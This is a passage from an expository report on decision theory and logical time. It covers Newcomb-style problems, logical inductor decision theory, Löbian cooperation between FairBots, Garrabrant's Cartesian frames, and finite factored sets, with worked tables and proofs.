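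If the agent has the stronger axioms, it can prove that the predictor will be right. It therefore proves that taking only the closed box leads to $1,000,000, finds no proof of anything better, and takes that box. If the predictor has the stronger axioms and the agent has the computing power, the predictor can reason as follows:

1. If the box is full, the agent will prove that it is full. It will then prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and take both.
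2. If the box is empty, the agent will prove that it is empty. The best result it can then prove is $1,000 for taking both boxes, so it will again take both.
3. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case, and the predictor leaves the closed box empty.

Anyone outside the problem who trusts the predictor's axioms can see that an agent would do better by acting as if it controlled the prediction. This weakens the defense that the agent cannot prove those axioms consistent and so has no reason to trust the prediction. Unlike a rock with "both boxes" painted on it, which would give the same answer for every agent, this predictor would fill the box for an agent that it could prove would leave the $1,000 behind.

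The same thing can happen in bargaining. Two players each write down a sum. If the sums total at most $10, each player receives what she wrote; otherwise both get nothing. A human facing a superintelligence can write $9, knowing that the superintelligence will predict this and write $1.

Garrabrant returned to the problem in 2020, in the suggestions for further research that follow *Time in Cartesian Frames*. He imagines an agent that receives a proof of what it will do and then chooses. Its choice determines whether it receives the proof at all. If the agent would take both boxes on receiving a proof that it takes one, then no such proof exists, provided the axioms are sound. Garrabrant therefore wants to say that the decision about how to respond to a proof comes before the proof in logical time. He adds that the proof must compress the agent's deliberation for the agent to take it in,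 and concludes that the full proof cannot be a true input to the choice. This resembles Drescher's advice for the transparent boxes, but Garrabrant offered it as an intuition, without a rule for finding which facts are early enough to use.

### The stages of a logical inductor as a clock

A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them in stages. It works much like a betting market, in which traders bet on the statements and the algorithm sets prices so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Its probabilities at stage *n* are written P_*n*. These stages give one way to measure how early a mathematical fact is. A statement whose probability settles on the right answer by stage 100 is earlier than one whose probability does so only at stage 10,000.

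Garrabrant (2017) showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that agents who use such probabilities in the obvious way can choose badly. In one problem, an agent takes either $5 or $10 and also receives $100 multiplied by the probability that P_*n* gives to its taking the $5. It would do best to take the $5 predictably, for a total of about $105. But it can look up P_*n*, which is a fixed number when it chooses, so it nearly always takes the $10 and ends up with little more than $10. Random experiments do not correct the mistake, because the inductor cannot predict them. Its probability is the same whichever bill an experiment selects, so the agent learns only that the $10 bill pays $5 more.

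In a second problem, the agent knows a bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that a powerful predictor does not know. If the bit is 1, the agent receives, on top of the bill it takes, $100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1. With an accurate predictor, that policy averages 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $110 = $57.50, compared with $10 for always taking the $10. But once the agent knows the bit, it has no reason to follow the policy. On 0, the agent's payoff does not depend on the predictor's estimate, and on 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done on 0. Garrabrant compares this to poker and to keeping a secret, where people do well to act the same whether or not they have something to hide.

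An ordinary updateless agent would solve the second problem by going back to the probabilities it had before it learned the bit. Garrabrant did not know how to do this with a logical inductor, because its early probabilities do not give a later agent a considered view of the possibilities to return to.

In October 2017, Garrabrant gave a more general explanation in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*. In the simple models of updateless choice, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only empirical facts, so its later selves can follow the original policy without thinking. When the agent also learns mathematics, its later selves are smarter than the one that chose the policy. The early agent cannot list a response to every theorem it might learn, so it must choose a complicated program and hand control to something more powerful that it does not understand.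 He regards this as the same kind of problem people face when they try to direct an AI more capable than themselves.

Demski's answer, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), was to choose the policy at an early stage *f*(*n*) and apply it to what the inductor knows at the later stage *n*. He tested this on a counterfactual mugging in which Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact that is hard to compute, such as whether some remote digit of π is even. Let *q* be the probability of heads at stage *f*(*n*). With Nesov's payoffs, a policy of paying is worth

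$10,000*q* − $100(1 − *q*),

which is positive as long as *q* is above about 0.0099. At a stage where *q* is still close to one half, the agent chooses to pay.

If the agent chooses too late, it has already computed the digit and *q* is near zero, so it refuses to pay and loses what the policy would have earned on heads. If it chooses too early, the market has learned little, and its prices may give substantial probability to statements that a little more arithmetic would rule out. The agent then gives up real gains to do better in worlds where simple falsehoods are true. Demski regards this trade-off as unavoidable, because an agent that wants to pay even when the digit is easy to compute has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

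The agent-simulates-predictor problem works out in much the same way. The predictor runs the inductor to some stage before *n* and fills the box if the inductor gives at least 95% probability to the agent taking one box. If the agent chooses its policy early enough, the predictor can reproduce that choice and respond to it, so the agent does best with a policy of predictably taking one box. It could even take both boxes slightly less than 5% of the time. If the agent chooses after the predictor's stage, it already knows what is in the box and takes both.

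Demski called policy selection "a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how to choose *f*. It also fails on Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as an experiment. Demski sketches a proof that the agent eventually becomes convinced that crossing is always dangerous. Choosing the policy earlier only postpones this, as long as *f*(*n*) keeps growing. He concludes that a decision problem looks different at each level of computing power, and that no level gives the one correct description of what each option leads to. Martín Soto doubts the whole approach in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, partly because mistaken early beliefs can trap them and they coordinate less well with one another.

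### Why Demski treats every game as a repeated game

Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) set out logical time as a general way of thinking, although he meant it as an aid to intuition and had no interest in defining it formally. For example, a chess player thinks about moving her bishop, works out that she would lose within a few moves, and moves something else. The imagined game never takes place, but the real game depends on its outcome, so the real game is logically later.

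An agent facing a decision can likewise examine smaller versions of the same problem, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. Demski concludes that a game played only once still has a history. A player in a single prisoner's dilemma can therefore use tit-for-tat, copying the other player's previous move, by treating the versions in which both had thought for less time as earlier rounds. This makes cooperation possible, but it also introduces a known problem with repeated games, which is that almost any pattern of play can be stable, including one in which both players nearly always defect.

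Predicting someone means being logically later than her, so two agents who try to predict each other compete to be later. But being earlier can also be an advantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who has visibly settled on going straight leaves the other to react. In the equilibria of standard game theory, each of two players chooses the best response to the other's choice, so each is in effect later than the other. Demski leaves open whether such a loop is possible in logical time or is a flaw in the theory.

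He suggests two clocks for logical time. The first is the order in which a program would prove all theorems, for example from shorter proofs to longer ones. This clock has two dimensions, proof length and axiom strength, because stronger axioms can make proofs shorter. In the agent simulates predictor problem, the predictor has stronger axioms and can find shorter proofs, so the agent treats the prediction as earlier than its own choice and beyond its control. The second clock is the stage a logical inductor has reached. It combines both dimensions, because the inductor eventually learns to anticipate what stronger axioms would prove.

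Demski argues that the second clock also removes the loop between an agent and its predictor. An early inductor can predict a much later agent that behaves regularly, but with some risk of error, and the agent's actual choice always adds a little information. This shows that the prediction depends on the regular pattern behind the act, not on the act itself. An agent that recognises this still has to decide whether it controls that pattern.

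### Two programs that cooperate by proof

Two programs called FairBots produce a loop without either being stronger than the other. They play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can read the other's source code. Each FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If its axioms are sound, it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

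When two FairBots meet, each has to reason about a program that is reasoning about it. If they simulated each other instead, neither simulation would ever finish. Löb's theorem shows that both find proofs and cooperate. It rules out the other outcome that seems consistent at first, in which there are no proofs to find and both defect.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. Write □X for "X has a proof". If each program can search for as long as it needs, their source code gives

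A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

Let C be the statement that both cooperate.

1. Suppose that C has a proof.
2. A proof of C contains a proof of each half, so □A and □B both hold.
3. From □B it follows that the first program cooperates, and from □A that the second does. So C is true.
4. This establishes □C → C. The argument uses only the source code and basic facts about proofs, so the programs' own axioms are enough to carry it out.
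5. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove □C → C can prove C. So C has a proof.
6. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The fifth step is surprising, but it follows from Löb's theorem, which has a short proof. The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L has a proof, then C". Suppose L has a proof. Then one can prove that C holds if L has a proof. One can also prove that L has a proof, by checking it. Together these give a proof of C, so C is true by the fourth step. This shows that if L has a proof, then C is true, which is L itself. The argument has therefore proved L, and C follows.

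In the five-and-ten problem, the same theorem led an agent to take the smaller bill. Here, with Drescher's payoffs, it results in each player getting $99 instead of $1. The argument still works if the two FairBots are not exact copies, for example if one has extra comments in its code or searches through proofs in a different order.

Each program cooperates because there is a proof that the other does. If a programmer replaced the second with a program that always defects, the first would find no proof of cooperation and would defect. Replacing the first would change the second in the same way. By the test of intervention, each act therefore causes the other. A causal graph would need arrows in both directions, which Pearl's rules forbid. The order in which the programs run doesn't show which act is the cause, because one could run on Monday and the other on Friday, in either order, with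 the same result.

### The diagnosis in *Saving Time*

In MIRI's *Saving Time* (May 2021), Garrabrant uses the FairBots to explain why a second kind of time is not enough to solve puzzles like Newcomb's, and he names two problems.

One problem is that nobody understands where logical time comes from or how an agent could learn it. Demski's clocks each depend on a particular program for finding proofs or assigning probabilities, and another program might reach the same facts in a different order. Two agents could then disagree about which of them is later in logical time. Garrabrant set this problem aside in the essay, and later work examined how an agent might infer logical causality.

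The other problem is that time seems to run in loops, partly because logical and physical time are entangled. Garrabrant imagines someone running a physics simulation of Newcomb's problem and tracking every atom. For her, the boxes are, in a useful sense, filled before the choice is made. But some of those atoms make up an agent that should not decide as if it could change nothing. One could say that the choice comes first from the agent's perspective and the filling of the boxes comes first from that of physics. Garrabrant thinks this is right but incomplete, and he expects there to be many systems of time.

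Garrabrant does not think it goes far enough, and the FairBots show why. One could give each program its own order of events, but he is not even sure which direction to assign to which program, and he thinks the loop is an important part of what happens between them. He finds a milder form of the problem in ordinary feedback. A heater affects a room's temperature, which affects the heater, but treating the temperature at each moment as a separate variable removes that loop. For the FairBots, he mainly hoped that abstraction would help, with an abstract proof of cooperation coming before the detailed running of either program.

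## Cartesian frames: choice as the starting point, 2020

In October 2020, seven months before *Saving Time*, Garrabrant first tried to derive time from choice. He set aside programs and proofs and asked how much of an order of events follows from an agent's options alone. He used a *Cartesian frame*, a table that pairs each action the agent could take with each state its environment could be in.

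### Rows, columns and worlds

A Cartesian frame over a set *W* of possible worlds consists of a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of possible environments, and a function

· : *A* × *E* → *W*.

*A* × *E* is the set of all pairs of an option and an environment. For each pair, the function returns the world *a* · *e* that results when the agent takes option *a* in environment *e*. A finite frame is a table with a row for each option, a column for each environment and a world in each cell.

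In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant assumes that the agent can freely choose a row. His definition has no inputs or outputs, and it does not assume that the agent is an object that lasts through time. In the usual AI model, which he associates with the researcher Marcus Hutter, an agent and its environment exchange inputs and outputs step by step across a fixed boundary. Garrabrant wanted to derive all of these features from the table. A row can stand for a brief act or a long process, such as pressing a button every day for five years.

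Garrabrant compares the task to reconstructing a game tree from a payoff table. A tree for chess or bargaining shows who moves when and what each player knows at that point. The table has a row or column for each complete strategy, but it doesn't show the order of moves. Garrabrant wanted to know how much of that order one can recover only from which cells contain the same world.

### Control and observation

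An agent can *ensure* a set of worlds S if some row lies entirely inside S, and *prevent* it if some row lies entirely outside S. If it can do both, it *controls* S. This theory uses control in place of outputs.

Cartesian frames use observation in place of inputs. An agent can observe a fact about the world, in this sense, if it can make its choice depend on that fact. More precisely, it can observe whether the world is in S if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that gives the same result as the first when the world is in S and the same result as the second when it is not.

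The slides *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) illustrate both definitions with an umbrella. Someone who must decide whether to carry one without knowing the weather has two options. She controls whether she has an umbrella and observes nothing. If she can check the weather first, she has two further options: carrying the umbrella only in rain or only in sunshine. She then observes whether it rains and also controls whether her umbrella matches the weather. The definitions give odd results in extreme cases. If a meteor might strike before she is born, she controls nothing, because none of her options rules out the meteor. Yet she counts as observing the meteor, because all her options have the same result when it strikes.

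No agent can both control and observe the same thing, as long as there is at least one possible environment. Suppose an agent controls S, so that it has one option that guarantees the world is in S and another that guarantees it is not. If the agent could also observe S, it would have an option that acts like the second when the world is in S and like the first when it is not. Under that option, the world would be in S exactly when it was not in S, which is impossible. An agent who resolves to do the opposite of any announced prediction runs into the same contradiction. Garrabrant saw this result as a first hint of time, because what an agent can observe seems to come before what it can control.

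Nozick's two payoff tables for Newcomb's problem correspond to two different frames. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a paper for philosophers, uses the one with columns for a full and an empty closed box. No row in that frame guarantees a full box, so the agent does not control what is in it. The other frame has columns for a "right" and a "wrong" prediction. If the predictor never errs, only the "right" column remains, and the agent then controls whether the box is full. As with causal graphs, whoever draws the columns decides in advance what the choice can affect.

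### Yosef and Zoe choose a number

Unlike these examples, the game in *Time in Cartesian Frames* has an agent that acts more than once. Two players write a three-digit binary number together. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe the second, and Yosef the third. The worlds are the eight numbers from 000 to 111.

Zoe has four strategies: choose 0, choose 1, copy Yosef's first digit, or reverse it. Yosef chooses the first digit and one of four rules for the third: write 0, write 1, copy Zoe's digit, or reverse it. He therefore has 2 × 4 = 8 options.

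| Yosef's first digit, then his rule for the third | Zoe chooses 0 | Zoe chooses 1 | Zoe copies | Zoe reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy Zoe | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then reverse Zoe | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1, then copy Zoe | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
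| 1, then reverse Zoe | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Yosef knows Zoe's digit when he writes the third one, but the second digit is not observable in this frame. To observe it, he would have to be able to make his whole choice depend on it, including the first digit. Suppose he plans to start with 1 if the second digit is 0, and with 0 if it is 1. This plan requires the first two digits to differ, but if Zoe copies, they are the same, so no row of the table fits this plan.

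Garrabrant's solution is to assign the first digit to the environment, which he calls *externalizing* it. In his *Alignment Newsletter* summary of the theory, the AI researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of Alice, who decides whether to cook or eat out and then picks a recipe or a restaurant. If the environment determines whether she cooks, the remaining agent must choose both a recipe in case she cooks and a restaurant in case she eats out.

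Likewise, the Yosef who remains no longer chooses the first digit, but he needs a rule for the third digit whichever way the number starts. The environments are now the four possible beginnings, 00, 01, 10 and 11. He can follow each with a 0 or a 1, so he has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 options. Five of them are:

| Yosef's rule for the third digit | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 000 | 010 | 100 | 110 |
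| always 1 | 001 | 011 | 101 | 111 |
| copy the second digit | 000 | 011 | 100 | 111 |
| copy the first digit | 000 | 010 | 101 | 111 |
| reverse the second digit after 0, copy it after 1 | 001 | 010 | 100 | 111 |

The other eleven rows are the remaining ways to fill in the third digit.

Surprisingly, Yosef has more options after losing control of a digit. In the first frame, if he starts with 0, his rule for numbers that start with 1 makes no difference, so plans that differ only in that rule count as one option. Once the environment supplies the first digit, his rules for 0 and for 1 both matter, so he has 4 × 4 = 16 options.

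In the new frame, Yosef can observe the second digit. For any two rows, combining the entries under 00 and 10 from one with the entries under 01 and 11 from the other always gives one of the sixteen rows. For example, combining "always 0" with "always 1" this way gives "copy the second digit".

Let *T* be a partition of the worlds, such as grouping numbers by their first digit. A question is *observable after time T* in a frame if it is observable once the agent has handed *T* over to the environment. In Shah's example, Alice plays white in a chess game. Bob's first move is not observable in her original frame, because her own first move cannot depend on it, but it is observable after she has handed over her first move.

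### Time as an ever finer partition

The definition treats a time as a partition of complete world histories. Two histories belong to the same part if they agree on everything up to that time. More histories differ as time passes, so each partition refines the one before it. In the game, the eight numbers start in a single part, and by the end each is in its own part.

| Digits handed over | Parts | Yosef's options | Digits he controls | Digits he observes |
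|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 8 | first and third | none |
| first | 2 | 16 | third | first and second |
| first and second | 4 | 16 | third | first and second |
| all three | 8 | 1 | none | all three |

Zoe's turn changes nothing in Yosef's frame. Once he has given up the first digit, all his remaining choices can depend on her digit, whether or not she has written it yet. The order is therefore relative to an agent. Zoe's frame is the original table with rows and columns swapped, where she observes the first digit from the start.

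Garrabrant proves that the pattern in the table is general. As partitions get finer, what the agent controls never grows, and what it observes never shrinks.

The earlier agent controls everything that the later agent controls. If the later agent has a plan that guarantees S whatever the earlier moves were, the earlier agent can make any earlier moves and then follow that plan, so it can guarantee S too. The same argument applies to preventing S. The converse is false, because Yosef controls the first digit only at the start.

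If the earlier agent can observe S, so can the later agent. Take any two plans for the later agent. For each possible set of earlier moves, the earlier agent has an option that follows the first plan if S is true and the second if S is false. Both plans start from those same moves, so this option does too. Combining these options, one for each set of earlier moves, gives the later agent a plan that depends on S in the same way.

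Garrabrant concludes that one can think of time as a kind of ritual in which an agent gives up control of the world and gains the ability to respond to it. Each frame in the sequence describes the agent from some time onwards rather than at a single moment, which he thinks is the more natural way to picture an agent that persists.

But the theorem holds for any sequence of successively finer partitions, including one in which Yosef hands over the third digit first, so it does not determine which sequence is time. In the example, Garrabrant supplied the right sequence because he already knew the order of play.

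### Distinguishing worlds or eliminating them

Garrabrant calls this an updateless view of time, because worlds become distinct from one another but none disappears. In the alternative, updateful view, time is a set of worlds that shrinks as the agent discards those it has ruled out.

On the updateful view, once Yosef has written a 0, the numbers that start with 1 are no longer possible. He has four options left, one for each rule about the third digit, and Zoe has two strategies, since all that matters now is whether her digit is 0 or 1. On the updateless view, Yosef still has sixteen options, because his plan also covers the numbers that start with 1. Garrabrant and colleagues model commitment in a way similar to the updateful view, treating an agent that has given up some of its options as a subagent of its earlier self.

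The same difference determines whether an agent pays in the counterfactual mugging. Garrabrant considered the updateless view better motivated, but it assumes that the set of possible worlds is already given. He saw this as a major open problem when the agent is uncertain about mathematics.

Garrabrant was also unsure that nested partitions were the best way to define time. In a comment on *Time in Cartesian Frames*, he suggests looking at pairs of partitions, *U* and *V*, such that some subagent could choose the answer to *U* while observing the answer to *V*. For example, Yosef can choose the first and third digits while observing nothing, or choose only the third while observing the first two. Any pair that works still works if either partition is made coarser, so the informative pairs are those where *U* is as fine as it can be for a given *V*. Garrabrant thought this frontier between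 choice and observation looked a lot like time. One advantage over his main definition is that it doesn't need a sequence of times given in advance. He left the proposal as a sketch, though a reader who asked whether "could choose" meant ensuring or controlling then worked out that the two are almost the same for partitions.

### Choice from the inside

Shah points out that a theory taking free choice as fundamental does not apply directly to deterministic physical laws. It describes what agency looks like "from the inside", and it is appropriate once one has decided to model part of the world as making choices.

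He shows this with a deliberately unnatural agent. The atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the environment determines whether the ice sheets melt. The world is hot if both happen, cool if neither does and neutral otherwise. By trapping sunlight, the atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral. By letting it escape, it can prevent a hot world. It controls nothing, because there is no property that it can both ensure and prevent. The definitions apply to the atmosphere as well as they do to Yosef, so they can't test whether something is an agent. Shah therefore warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

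If physics is deterministic, the state of everything else determines what the atmosphere will do, and the same is true of Yosef's brain. A frame that listed only what happens would have a single row. Its agent would observe everything and control nothing, like Yosef after the third digit. The other rows come from treating the choice as open, as Ramsey's deliberator does with her own act. This does not solve the five-and-ten problem for an agent that knows its own source code, because the frame includes the row for the untaken $10 bill without an explanation of what makes that row's entries correct.

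Shah still liked the theory, mainly because it allows comparison between different ways of drawing the boundary between an agent and its environment. For example, the agent can be a sports team, with the field and the opposing team as its environment, or a single player, with her teammates also part of the environment. The theory also makes precise how the player's options relate to the team's.

### The product that Garrabrant had assumed

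Garrabrant himself was dissatisfied with the function from *A* × *E* to *W*. He told the AI researcher Daniel Filan in a 2021 podcast interview, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, that he had wanted to derive time and other notions that agent models usually treat as basic. When he finished the work on frames, he felt that the function, which he had treated as basic, also needed to be derived.

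Part of the problem was easy to fix. A function is a relation between two sets that satisfies an extra condition, which here is that each pair of an option and an environment goes with exactly one world. The product *A* × *E* was harder, because the frame assumes that either the agent's choice or the environment can change while the other stays fixed.

The game with Zoe has only eight worlds, but the first table has 32 cells because it pairs every option of Yosef's with every strategy of Zoe's. Each number appears in four cells, so the finished number isn't enough to tell which option Yosef took or which strategy Zoe followed. The independence of option and strategy is a feature of the table and can't be explained by the set of eight numbers.

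Garrabrant wanted to express the product, too, as a relation that satisfies extra conditions. Searching for those conditions led him to study what makes two questions about the world independent, and from there to finite factored sets.

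## Finite factored sets: the choice as a factor, 2021

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) starts from the possible worlds alone, works out what it takes to write them as a product, and derives independence and time from that product. A Cartesian frame instead assumes a product of options and environments. He remarks that a factored set with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame that doesn't specify which factor is the agent and which is the environment. In his view, factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time, which Cartesian frames mostly fail to do.

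### Writing a list of worlds as a product

A partition splits a set of worlds into non-overlapping parts that add up to the whole. A *factorization* expresses the set as a product instead. It is a collection of partitions, each with at least two parts, such that any choice of one part from each partition has exactly one world in common. These partitions are called *factors*. A finite factored set is a finite set of worlds together with one of its factorizations.

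If partitions are questions, this means the answers to all the factors together identify a single world, and every combination of answers occurs in some world. Questions that constrain each other therefore can't both be factors. With two coins, for example, "Did the first coin land heads?" and "How many coins landed heads?" can't both be factors, because there is no world where the first coin lands heads and the total number of heads is zero.

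MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a talk by Garrabrant, works through the set {0, 1, 2, 3}. One can ask whether a number in it is small (0 or 1) or large, even or odd, and inner (1 or 2) or outer. Any two of these questions form a factorization, because their answers together identify one number. For example, 3 is the only number that is large and odd, and the only one that is large and outer. The question "Which number is it?" is a factorization by itself, so the set has four factorizations.

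The numbers of parts in the factors multiply to the number of worlds. A set of five or seven worlds therefore has only one factorization, which has a single factor, but a set of eight has 1,681 factorizations and a set of twelve has more than 13 million. Garrabrant was surprised that an online encyclopedia of more than 300,000 number sequences did not list these counts, and he added them in April 2021. The counts matter for decision theory because they show that a list of worlds alone does little to determine which questions are independent.

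A factorization also makes it possible to combine two worlds. Exactly one world has the first world's answers to some chosen factors and the second world's answers to the rest. Garrabrant calls the rule that returns this world a *chimera function*. In the simplest case, changing the answer to a single factor and keeping all the other answers gives exactly one world. Garrabrant told Filan that one can therefore view a factored set as a theory of intervention.

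### Histories and the order between them

Suppose somebody tosses three coins. There are eight worlds, and the three coins are the factors. The *history* of a question is the smallest set of factors that determines its answer.

| Question | History |
|---|---|
| Did the first coin land heads? | first |
| Do the first and second coins match? | first, second |
| Did the first and second coins both land heads? | first, second |
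| Do the second and third coins match? | second, third |
| How many coins landed heads? | first, second, third |
| Did any coin land at all? | none, since the answer is always yes |

A history includes every factor that could matter. The history of whether two coins both land heads includes the second coin, even though the answer is already no if the first lands tails.

Garrabrant shows that a smallest set always exists. If two sets of factors, *G* and *H*, each settle a question, then the factors common to both also settle it, even when neither set contains the other. The proof starts with any two worlds, *s* and *t*, that agree on the common factors. A third world, *u*, is then built from the answers of *s* to the factors in *G* and the answers of *t* to the rest.

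1. *u* agrees with *s* on all of *G*, so the question has the same answer in *u* and *s*.
2. *u* also agrees with *t* on all of *H*, because *s* and *t* already agree wherever *H* overlaps with *G*. So the question has the same answer in *u* and *t*.
3. The question therefore has the same answer in *s* and *t*, although they need only agree on the common factors.

Two questions are *orthogonal* if their histories share no factor, and Garrabrant calls them *entangled* if they do. The first coin is orthogonal to whether the second and third coins match. X is *before* Y if the history of X is contained in the history of Y, and *strictly before* Y if Y's history also contains at least one other factor. So the first coin is strictly before the question of whether the first two match. "Do the first two match?" and "Did the first two both land heads?" have the same history, so each is before the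 other, but neither is strictly before. "Do the first and second match?" and "Do the second and third match?" are entangled because they share the second coin, but neither is before the other because neither history contains the other.

In this sense, one answer is strictly "before" another if it depends on only part of what the other depends on. The first doesn't have to produce the second. If Ann looks at the first coin and Ben looks at all three, what Ann knows is strictly before what Ben knows, even if they never meet.

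The MIRI talk compares histories to past light cones in relativity, the regions from which a signal could have reached an event. An earlier event's past light cone lies inside a later one's. Garrabrant's example is the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The cells of the starting grid are the factors. A cell's state after one step has nine starting cells in its history, and its state after two steps has 25. A cell at step one is strictly before a cell at step two if they are close enough that the first cell's nine starting cells are all among the second's 25. If the two cells are far apart, their histories don't overlap, and neither is before the other in structural time, even though step one comes first by the clock.

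A coarser question is never later than a finer one, since whatever settles the finer question also settles the coarser one. A factor's history contains only the factor itself, so nothing is strictly before it except questions with one possible answer. Garrabrant compared factors to prime numbers in this respect when he spoke to Filan. Where probabilities are involved, he thinks of factors as independent sources of randomness. If a later variable depends partly on an earlier one, the later variable can't be a factor, but the extra randomness that goes into it can.

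### Time as a consequence of independence

Garrabrant defines "before" through histories, and histories refer to factors. He then proves that the same order follows from orthogonality alone:

X is before Y if and only if every question orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X.

If the history of X lies inside the history of Y, then anything that shares no factor with Y shares none with X. Conversely, suppose the history of X does not lie inside that of Y. Then it contains some factor *b* that Y's history lacks. The question *b* is orthogonal to Y but not to X, so the condition fails.

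In the coin example, anything orthogonal to "Do the first two match?" depends only on the third coin, so it is also orthogonal to the first coin. The converse is false, because the second coin is orthogonal to the first coin but not to whether the two match. The first coin is therefore strictly before "Do the first two match?"

Someone who knew only which questions are orthogonal could thus work out their whole order in time. Spohn had to assume a direction of time. Here the direction comes from comparing what each question is independent of, even though independence itself is symmetric (if X is orthogonal to Y, then Y is orthogonal to X). Garrabrant holds that reading time this way is natural even outside his theory. In *Factored space models* (2024), Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues restate the result for random variables. They consider it enough to justify the name "structural time", but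 leave the philosophical defence for elsewhere.

They also show how to turn any causal graph into a factored set. Each node gets one factor for every combination of values its parents could take, and that factor gives the node's value if that combination occurs. If rain and a sprinkler can wet the lawn, the lawn has four factors, one for each combination of rain or no rain and sprinkler or no sprinkler. One node is strictly before another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. Structural time therefore agrees with the graph's arrows, and it also applies to questions that have no node in the graph.

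### What follows if the choice is a factor

If the agent's choice, C, is one of the factors, its history contains only C. It follows that C is either orthogonal to or before any other question X. If the history of X doesn't include C, the two histories share nothing, so X is orthogonal to C. If it does include C, the history of C lies inside the history of X, so C is before X.

Every question is therefore either orthogonal to the choice or no earlier than it, and "after the choice" comes to mean the same as "dependent on the choice". (There can be ties. If the agent picks an apple, a pear or a plum, the question "Does she pick the apple?" has the same history as her choice. With only two options, the choice ties only with itself.)

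People ordinarily reason from time to dependence. If the box was filled yesterday, they conclude that its contents can't depend on what the agent does today. Finite factored sets reverse this reasoning. If the contents depend on the choice, they come after it in the theory's ordering, even if the box was filled a day earlier. The theory doesn't include clock time, so this isn't a claim that a signal travels backwards.

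Treating the choice as a factor leaves the agent with almost no past. Yesterday's rain, which she can't affect, is orthogonal to her choice rather than before it, like a distant cell in the Game of Life. Her upbringing is not before it either, because only questions with a single possible answer are strictly before a factor. Spohn's graphs, in which acts have no parents, have the same feature. This idealisation is better suited to deciding what to do than to explaining how someone's past led to her choice.

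The result fails once the choice has two factors in its history. Suppose an agent takes only the closed box if she is both principled and calm, so her choice depends on her character and her mood. A predictor reads her character with a scanner that sometimes fails, so the factors are character, mood and scanner failure.

| Question | History | Relation to the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | character, mood | |
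| Character | character | strictly before it |
| Prediction | character, scanner failure | entangled with it, but neither before nor after |
| Scanner failure | scanner failure | orthogonal to it |

Now the prediction is correlated with the choice without coming after it. This is how a two-boxer sees Newcomb's problem.

One can restore the result by merging character and mood into a single factor, "state of mind", with four values. The choice then has one factor in its history, and the prediction comes strictly after the choice. The agent and the scanner are the same as before. The only difference is that the merged factorization does not allow her mood to vary while her character stays fixed. The order of time therefore depends on how finely one divides the agent, and the two-factor version requires no stranger facts than the one-factor version.

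### Three factorizations of Newcomb's problem

The following example is this report's, not Garrabrant's. It uses the four worlds of Newcomb's problem and three questions about them: the choice C (closed box or both), the contents P (full or empty), and M, whether the prediction is correct. Suppose that 70% of people take only the closed box, the rest take both, and the predictor is right for 90% of each group.

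| C | P | M | Share of people | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed box | full | right | 0.63 | $1,000,000 |
| closed box | empty | wrong | 0.07 | $0 |
| both boxes | full | wrong | 0.03 | $1,001,000 |
| both boxes | empty | right | 0.27 | $1,000 |

These worlds have the same structure as the numbers 0 to 3. Any two of the three questions form a factorization, and the question left out has both factors in its history. Each factorization implies its own order and gives a different result if an agent in the world "both boxes, empty" changes her choice.

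| Factors | Order | After changing the choice in "both boxes, empty" |
|---|---|---|
| C and P | C and P are orthogonal, and M comes after both | closed box, empty: $0 |
| C and M | C and M are orthogonal, and P comes after both | closed box, full: $1,000,000 |
| P and M | P and M are orthogonal, and C comes after both | no single answer |

With C and P as factors, the contents stay as they are when the choice changes, and the agent ends up with nothing. With C and M, the correctness of the prediction stays fixed, so the box fills when she gives up the $1,000. With P and M, the choice is not a factor, so it changes only if P or M changes. Filling the box while the prediction stays right leads to "closed box, full", where she takes only the closed box and gets a million dollars. Making the prediction wrong while the box stays empty leads to "closed box, empty", where she also takes only the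 closed box but gets nothing.

The factorization whose only factor is "Which world is it?" doesn't help, because every question with more than one answer then has the same history. Of the choice, the contents and the correctness of the prediction, none comes strictly before another.

To value an option, one sets the choice to that option and averages over the other factor. If that factor is M, the prediction is right with probability 0.9, and the values are the evidential agent's: $900,000 for the closed box and $101,000 for both. If it is P, the box is full with probability 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66:

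- closed box: 0.66 × $1,000,000 = $660,000
- both boxes: 0.66 × $1,001,000 + 0.34 × $1,000 = $661,000

These values are for a causal agent who thinks the box is full with probability 0.66. All the numbers come from the same table of shares. The advice changes only when we hold a different question fixed while varying the choice.

### Inferring the order from frequencies

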